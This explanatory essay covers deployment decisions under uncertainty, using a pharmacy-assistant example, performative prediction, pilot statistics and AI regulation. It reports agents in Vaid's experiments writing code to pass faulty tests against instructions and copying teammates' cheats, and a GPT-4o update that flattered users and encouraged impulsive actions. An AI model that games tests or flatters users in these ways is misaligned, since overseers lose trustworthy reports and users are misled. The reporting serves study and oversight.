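Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but a firm that looked only at its own decisions would not notice that every other firm was rejecting the same people.

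Monoculture isn't always harmful, though. In another version of the simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked more, on average, when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did best with the newest models, whose accuracy outweighed the harm from their similarity. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But the average over a whole market can look fine even when a few people do very badly, such as applicants whom every firm rejects.

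### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues gave this a mathematical form in 2020 and called it performative prediction. A model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

Here θ is the model, z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average. The important term is D(θ), the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model. Unlike the distribution in an ordinary test, D(θ) depends on the model, so deploying the model itself causes a distribution shift.

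Suppose the pharmacy's app forecasts the waiting time at a branch. Without a forecast, people wait 30 minutes. When the app shows a long wait, some customers come later, so a forecast of f minutes leads to a wait of 30 − f/2 minutes. A forecast based on the old data would be 30 minutes, but once the app shows it, the wait falls to 15. If the chain updates the forecast to 15, more people come and the wait rises to 22.5. With further updates, the forecast approaches 20 minutes, where it matches the wait it produces. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that Perdomo and colleagues call such a fixed point performatively stable.

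Updating the forecast doesn't always make it converge. If customers reacted more strongly and the wait were 50 − 1.5f, a forecast of 20 would still be exactly right. But a forecast of 22 would lead to a wait of 17. Using 17 as the next forecast would lead to a wait of 24.5, and using 24.5 would lead to 13.25. A test on last year's waiting times couldn't distinguish the two cases, because nobody had seen a forecast last year.

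Accurate predictions can have bad consequences. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to forecast which customers will finish a course of antibiotics, and pharmacists make reminder calls only to those the model predicts will finish. Suppose also that everyone who gets a call finishes and nobody else does. If the model predicts that everyone will finish, everyone gets a call and finishes, so its error rate is zero. A model that predicts no one will finish also has an error rate of zero, because no one gets a call and no one finishes the treatment.

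*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it helps to produce and still have the highest possible performative risk. For instance, suppose a customer's chance of finishing always becomes whatever the model forecasts. Any forecast would then be calibrated, but forecasting 50% for everyone would make the outcomes as unpredictable as coin tosses.

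Some predictions make themselves true. The sociologists MacKenzie and Millo found that the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing financial options, became more accurate because traders used it. The strength of such effects is harder to estimate for a general-purpose assistant. Telling a customer when a shop opens on Sunday won't change its hours, but a million answers about which cold remedy works best could easily change what people buy.

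### Behaviour that spreads between agents

When agents work together, one agent's output can change how the others behave. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. They could submit honest code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

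In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An evaluator who tested single agents and multiplied the 7% by the number of agents would have badly underestimated the cheating in teams.

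Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. They had seen a method in the record that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbours, 30% were cheating three rounds after the behaviour began to spread, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

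The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also designed the experiments to tempt the agents, as honest code could never pass. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often a chain of copied cheats would start in ordinary work. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

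The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. It cautions that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced each other.

The pharmacy's assistant works alone, which removes this risk for now. If the chain later added agents that order stock and handle complaints, and let them read each other's records, it would have to test them together.

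### Why effects can stay disputed for years

Penda could compare clinicians with and without its tool because it had randomly chosen which clinicians got it. Nobody can do this for a whole economy, and four years after ChatGPT's release, researchers still disagree about whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in the payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

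Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because they come from different labour markets and one concerns employment while the other concerns hiring. The 19% gap in the US comparison could also have arisen in different ways. If each group started with 100 young workers, the exposed group could have fallen to 81 while the other stayed at 100. Or the exposed group could have fallen to 89 while the other grew to 110, perhaps because an ageing population needed more carers. In the second case, only 11% of the exposed jobs disappeared, and part of the gap would have nothing to do with AI. Interest rates or a correction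 after rapid hiring during the pandemic could also affect some occupations more than others.

The US gap has grown steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025, so it is unlikely to be a brief fluctuation. It still seems too early to say how much of it AI caused. Measuring the models' error rates more precisely wouldn't settle the question, because employers may hire fewer beginners when a model is good enough for the work or when they only expect it to be soon.

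### Unmeasured, unforeseen and unforeseeable

Some consequences are unknown only because nobody has measured them. The pharmacy chain could phone a sample of customers and ask what they did after reading an answer. The effect on the skills of Penda's clinicians is harder to measure. During the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% for clinicians who could see the signals, but not for the others, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such a tool could instead weaken clinicians' skills. Finding out which effect is larger would take years, but researchers know what to measure.

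Rare benefits are as hard to measure as rare harms. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One such case would hardly change the average result in a trial of 9,000 patients, though it may matter more to that family than all the tool's other advice.

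A consequence is unforeseen if nobody thought of it beforehand, although someone could have. Penda's tests before launch didn't reveal that the tool would become too slow when many clinicians used it at once. Staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work. Benefits can be unforeseen too. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. The lower spending could be a chance finding, since they examined several kinds of medicine, and the comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

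Other consequences can't be foreseen in detail because they depend on choices people haven't made yet. The chain can reasonably expect customers to change their habits once they have an assistant that answers at any hour. Some may stop phoning the pharmacist, and others may ask about symptoms they were too embarrassed to mention to a person. How many do either will depend partly on what other companies offer, what the newspapers report and what customers' friends tell them. More testing before launch would not supply that information, because it doesn't exist yet.

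## How to decide on deployment when the consequences are uncertain

The pharmacy chain has to decide whether to launch the assistant without some of the information it would like, because that information won't exist until after the launch. Keeping things as they are wouldn't avoid mistakes either, since customers already phone a busy pharmacist, search the web or guess. The chain has to compare the assistant with those alternatives.

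For one year, the comparison is

expected gain = B − c × N × (p − p₀)

where B is the benefit after running costs and ordinary errors, c is the average cost of a severe error, and N is the number of questions. The chance that a question leads to a severe error is p with the assistant and p₀ without it.

Suppose B is $3 million and c is $20,000. The chain found no severe errors in 3,000 test answers, but by the rule of three there could still be up to 1,000 a year. If the chain cautiously assumes that customers would make no such mistakes without the assistant (p₀ = 0), 1,000 severe errors would cost $20 million, nearly seven times the benefit.

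The $20 million is the loss at the highest plausible rate, not the expected loss. A more useful figure is the number of severe errors that would cancel out the benefit, which is 150 a year, or one in about 6,700 questions. The chain would need 20,000 answers without a severe error to show that the rate is lower. If customers currently make 100 equally serious mistakes a year, the break-even number rises to 250. But the chain probably knows the number of current mistakes even less well than the model's error rate, since nobody records what people do after guessing.

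Even if the total benefit clearly outweighed the total harm, that wouldn't make the launch fair, because the chain would get much of the benefit while a few customers, some of them children, would suffer the harm.

### Running a pilot

The chain could first try the assistant on 50,000 real questions. If it found no severe errors, the upper bound on their rate would fall to 0.006%, or 60 a year. That many errors would cost $1.2 million, so a full launch would pay off even at that rate.

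However, the pilot could hurt people. If the true rate of severe errors were 0.1%, a pilot of 50,000 questions would cause about 50 of them. Those errors would cost $1 million, while the pilot would bring only $150,000 in benefits.

Starting with a fraction of the traffic limits the damage. At full traffic the assistant would answer about 2,700 questions a day. If the severe error rate were 0.1% and the chain took two weeks to notice, the assistant would make about 38 severe errors. With a tenth of the traffic it would make about four, but the pilot would take six months instead of 18 days.

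The chain also has to find out about severe errors when they happen. A parent who gives the wrong dose may never connect the child's illness with the assistant. If the chain learns of only a share d of severe errors, the bound after n questions with none reported is

3 / (n × d)

If the chain learns of half of the severe errors, a pilot with none reported is still consistent with up to 120 a year, which would cost $2.4 million. If it learns of a tenth, the upper bound is 600 a year, or $12 million. If it learns of less than 40%, a pilot of this size can't show that the launch would pay off, even with no severe errors reported.

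Pharmacists could largely solve both problems by checking the pilot's roughly 5,000 answers about medicines before customers see them. At $4 a check, this would cost $20,000, the same as one severe error. The checks wouldn't catch severe errors in answers that seem routine. They also wouldn't show what customers do with wrong advice, because the pharmacists would correct most of it.

### What a pilot misses

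An 18-day pilot in June includes no flu season, and it may end before people who try to trick chatbots have heard of the assistant. A longer pilot would be more likely to include both.

The pilot would help less with slow effects. If customers phone pharmacists less often during it, they might be trying something new or changing their habits for good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in judging whether AI weakens people's skills and independence. There are few long-term studies, and researchers don't agree on how to measure independence.

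Other effects appear only when many organisations use the same technology. A pilot at one chain can't show what happens when every pharmacy's assistant makes the same mistake, or when few customers still know how to read a leaflet. Nor could any company's pilot, however large, test whether small losses of independence could add up across a society and eventually cross a threshold. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility but call it highly speculative.

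### When nobody can defend a probability

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability for each possible error rate, and people can disagree about these probabilities without anyone making a mistake. Imagine two managers who both think the assistant would cause either 10 severe errors a year or 1,000. Before the test, one gave the higher rate a 50% chance and the other gave it 90%. An assistant with the higher rate would have had a 5% chance of getting through the test's 3,000 questions without a severe error, so passing the test should lower their estimates to about 5% and 32%.

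The first manager now expects a full launch to gain $1.8 million in its first year, and the second expects it to lose $3.5 million. They disagree only because they started from different probabilities, and neither has good evidence for theirs.

The table shows the first year's result for each option. The pilot runs at full traffic for 18 days, and the chain then continues only if the rate is low:

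| Option | 10 severe errors a year | 1,000 severe errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch fully now | gain of $2.8 million | loss of $17 million |
| Run the pilot first | gain of $2.8 million | loss of $0.85 million |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 |

One way to decide without probabilities is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which is called the maximin rule. Here that means not launching. The rule protects customers from risks they didn't choose, but it gives a very unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one, so applied strictly it would rule out almost anything new.

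Another worst-case rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the choice that would have been best in hindsight. Not launching could mean missing out on $2.8 million, and launching fully could mean an avoidable loss of $17 million. The pilot could leave the company at most $0.85 million worse off than the best choice, so it is the best option under this rule.

Both managers should also prefer the pilot to an immediate launch. With the pilot, the first expects to gain $2.6 million and the second $1.6 million. The improvement in the expected result from running the pilot is the value of information. The managers can agree to run it even though they disagree about the probability, because it would almost certainly show which of them is right.

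The chain may also have a better option that isn't in the table. It could launch fully but have a pharmacist check every answer about medicines, for $400,000 a year. If all severe errors come from those answers and pharmacists catch 90% of them, the chain gains about $2.6 million at the low rate and $0.6 million at the high one. Even the maximin rule would then favour launching. But if pharmacists catch less than 87%, the chain would lose money at the high rate, so it would need to measure what share they catch.

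The precautionary principle is less exact than these rules. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter version of the principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. This version is hard to apply consistently because a ban can also cause serious harm, for example by keeping a useful medical tool from patients.

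### Keeping the choice reversible

The pilot does well in the table only because the chain can stop it. If the chain had already closed its phone line and couldn't reopen it for a year, a dangerous assistant would cost $17 million instead of $0.85 million, and the second manager should oppose even the pilot.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that someone who makes an irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. Waiting is therefore worth more when a decision is hard to undo, but only if useful information will arrive in the meantime. If the chain waited a year without running any tests, it would give up $3 million in benefits and learn little.

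Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is one of the least reversible choices a developer can make. Anyone can then download the model, copy it and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't delete those copies. A company that offers a model only through its own service can change or withdraw it within days. Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove the safeguards from models with published weights and run them where nobody monitors their use.

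Testing the original model is therefore not enough before developers release its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for the worst misuse, including by people who deliberately retrain the model to cause harm. Developers could also offer a model through their own service first and publish the weights once they know more about the model's faults.

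Years of use without a catastrophe are some evidence that the open models people have used are safe, but only weak evidence about newer models that can do much more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is therefore slightly too strong in warning that the absence of a catastrophe from open models so far is not evidence of safety.

Published weights also have benefits, especially for researchers and small organisations that couldn't afford to train a model. They could make the pharmacy's choice safer too, because if the chain ran a downloaded model itself, the developer couldn't replace the tested version with an untested one.

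### Two dilemmas

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its consequences. By the time the consequences are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised relying less on forecasts and keeping decisions easy to correct.

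For the pharmacy chain, this would mean keeping the phone line staffed and making sure the chain can switch to another developer's model. Both cost money every year and may look wasteful if nothing goes wrong.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Collingridge was mainly concerned that changing course becomes harder over time. Bengio and colleagues add that early rules can also be mistakes that are hard to undo.

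AI has advanced fast enough to make this a practical worry. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, AI models went from barely producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A law written at the start of that period could easily have regulated the wrong things.

Part of the evidence gap exists because developers often don't disclose safety problems they found during development, for commercial reasons. Governments could narrow the gap by requiring developers to share this information, even before deciding whether any model is too dangerous.

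### Who has to prove what

The report's previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes policies that trigger protective measures when new evidence of a risk appears from policies that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. When the evidence is unclear, the first kind of policy allows the release and the second blocks it.

OpenAI releases models in stages and learns from how people use them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The argument for this is strong when tests are poor at finding problems. Penda Health, for example, discovered only in real clinics that its tool was too slow. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that real use helps it spot subtle problems and understand what matters most to users. Releasing models gradually also gives other people time to adapt while the models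 are still fairly weak.

Learning from use works best for harms that people notice quickly, that stay small in the first stage, and that somebody can repair. It works badly for slow effects and can't make up for an irreversible disaster. The first users also take risks, often without knowing it, so that later users are safer.

The argument for requiring proof of safety before release starts with developers' incentives. A developer knows the most about its model and earns money by releasing it, while much of the harm may fall on other people. For similar reasons, drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. If nobody has to provide evidence, a company that tests thoroughly may lose customers to one that doesn't.

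Deciding what counts as proof is difficult. Bengio and colleagues point out that other safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but that researchers can't yet provide such assurances for AI systems. A demand for proof could therefore become a ban, or produce paperwork that proves very little. For a narrow use like the pharmacy's, the chain could at least agree in advance that 20,000 clean answers would be enough, but nobody has a comparable number for all the uses of a general-purpose model.

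People who stress the harm of delay point to benefits that would arrive too late for some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Safety reports rarely include deaths like this, because nobody can name the people whom an earlier release would have saved.

For the pharmacy chain, a six-month delay costs $1.5 million in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 75 severe errors. This argument against delay is weaker when the benefits are uncertain, or when people could still receive almost all of them a few months later. It is also as much a reason to test faster as to release earlier.

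These positions overlap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for continuing to build smarter AI and for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) says OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. He thinks this amounts to having no limits, but that depends on who sets the thresholds and judges the safeguards.

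### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible US law for frontier models, the most capable ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main requirements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.
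- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

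The last requirement addresses the possibility of AI models building ever better models without human understanding or involvement. Amodei opposes a complete pause. He thinks that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to its own models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

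David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: large laboratories can easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but those costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

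That objection would be serious for a law covering every model, but the passages Lifland quotes apply only to frontier companies and models, so a business that adapts a small model would presumably be exempt. The objection is more convincing for a new company trying to reach the frontier, since the same testing costs would take a larger share of its income. Exempting small models also has a drawback, since people can download and customise some of them until few safeguards are left, as VandeHei and Allen note.

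Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. Companies could then release models without permission but would have to pay for the harm the models cause. The EU's stricter product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests encouraging insurance, since insurers could charge safer companies lower premiums.

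Liability works well for harms like a wrong dose given to a particular child, but less well for harms that are delayed, widespread or hard to trace. It is also limited by what a company owns, since the company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than that.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the outside testing and the power to block releases, but wants AI research to pause while governments negotiate an international agreement. His group's model predicts that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, though this forecast is very uncertain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop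 rather than just slow down.

Häggström's comparison is a worst-case argument that is persuasive if the edge is close and nobody can see it. Slowing down makes more sense if the extra time helps people find the edge. Sixty days could give outside testers time they often lack. Apollo Research, for instance, had little time to test GPT-6 Astra. But that is far too short to learn how a model affects people's skills or jobs.

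By early December 2026, the US had passed no such law.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU has gone further. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the British research institute BISI on the report of the same name.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

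The Act falls between the two approaches to proof. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need the Commission's approval before release. It also generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, whereas Amodei's plan would cover training and internal use.

If a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission can recall the model and stop further distribution, but the copies people have already downloaded will still work. The pharmacy chain also still needs to check its own assistant, because the Commission's evaluation of a general-purpose model wouldn't cover the chain's leaflets, instructions or customers.

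### How a flattering model passed its tests

A company can follow its own procedure and still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

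OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the model did well on standard sets of test prompts, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery, known in the field as sycophancy, and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the test and trial results.

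The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem. A model that had learned to please people would do well in it. A trial with ten times as many users would have given the same misleading result with a smaller margin of error.

Even evidence as vague as the testers' unease can be worth acting on. As an invented example, suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the others. If they report unease about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault rises from 5% to 24%. A week's delay to investigate would then probably be worthwhile.

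OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and watched the first reactions over the weekend. By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was fast because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, but it couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

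Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even small changes. These are sensible responses to this failure. The sycophancy tests will catch the same fault next time, but they won't help with a fault that nobody has named yet. The broader changes could help with that, and so might deployment simulation, which OpenAI developed later, if the audit identifies the new behaviour as a fault.

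For the pharmacy chain, the most useful lesson is to keep customer ratings separate from safety checks, because a parent may give a thumbs-up to a friendly, confident answer even if it gives the wrong dose.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Before any launch, the pharmacy chain should decide what would make it stop using the assistant. Afterward, managers will have budgets and reputations tied to the project and may be tempted to explain away bad news.

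A simple rule would be to suspend the assistant if the chain learns of three severe errors in a month. Suppose the chain learns of half of all severe errors. Under this rule, it would suspend the assistant in about 95% of months if the assistant causes 150 severe errors a year, the point at which it stops being worthwhile, and in about 1% of months if it causes only 10. The chain should still investigate every severe error immediately, since a single one may reveal a fixable fault.

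The rule depends on how many errors the chain learns about, so the chain can't rely on complaints alone. Each week, pharmacists could grade a random sample of answers, with extra weight on questions about medicines, and phone some of the customers to ask what they did. Each answer should include an easy way to report a problem. A fall in reports is reassuring only if people are still as likely to report a problem as before.

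Reports from other organisations would help too. If another pharmacy using the same model reports that the model confuses two strengths of children's paracetamol, the chain could test for this the same day. Amodei's proposed law would require developers to disclose serious incidents publicly. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have set up incident reporting systems, but that these are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be. Incident reports rarely include how many questions a model answered without trouble, so they are better for discovering faults than for estimating how often those faults occur.

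Suspending the assistant also has to be safe. If it answers 2,700 questions a day and the chain has kept only enough staff to answer 300, switching it off would leave thousands of people without advice, so managers would hesitate to do it. The chain should practise a suspension during the pilot, when the assistant handles only a tenth of the questions and the phone line can still take the rest.
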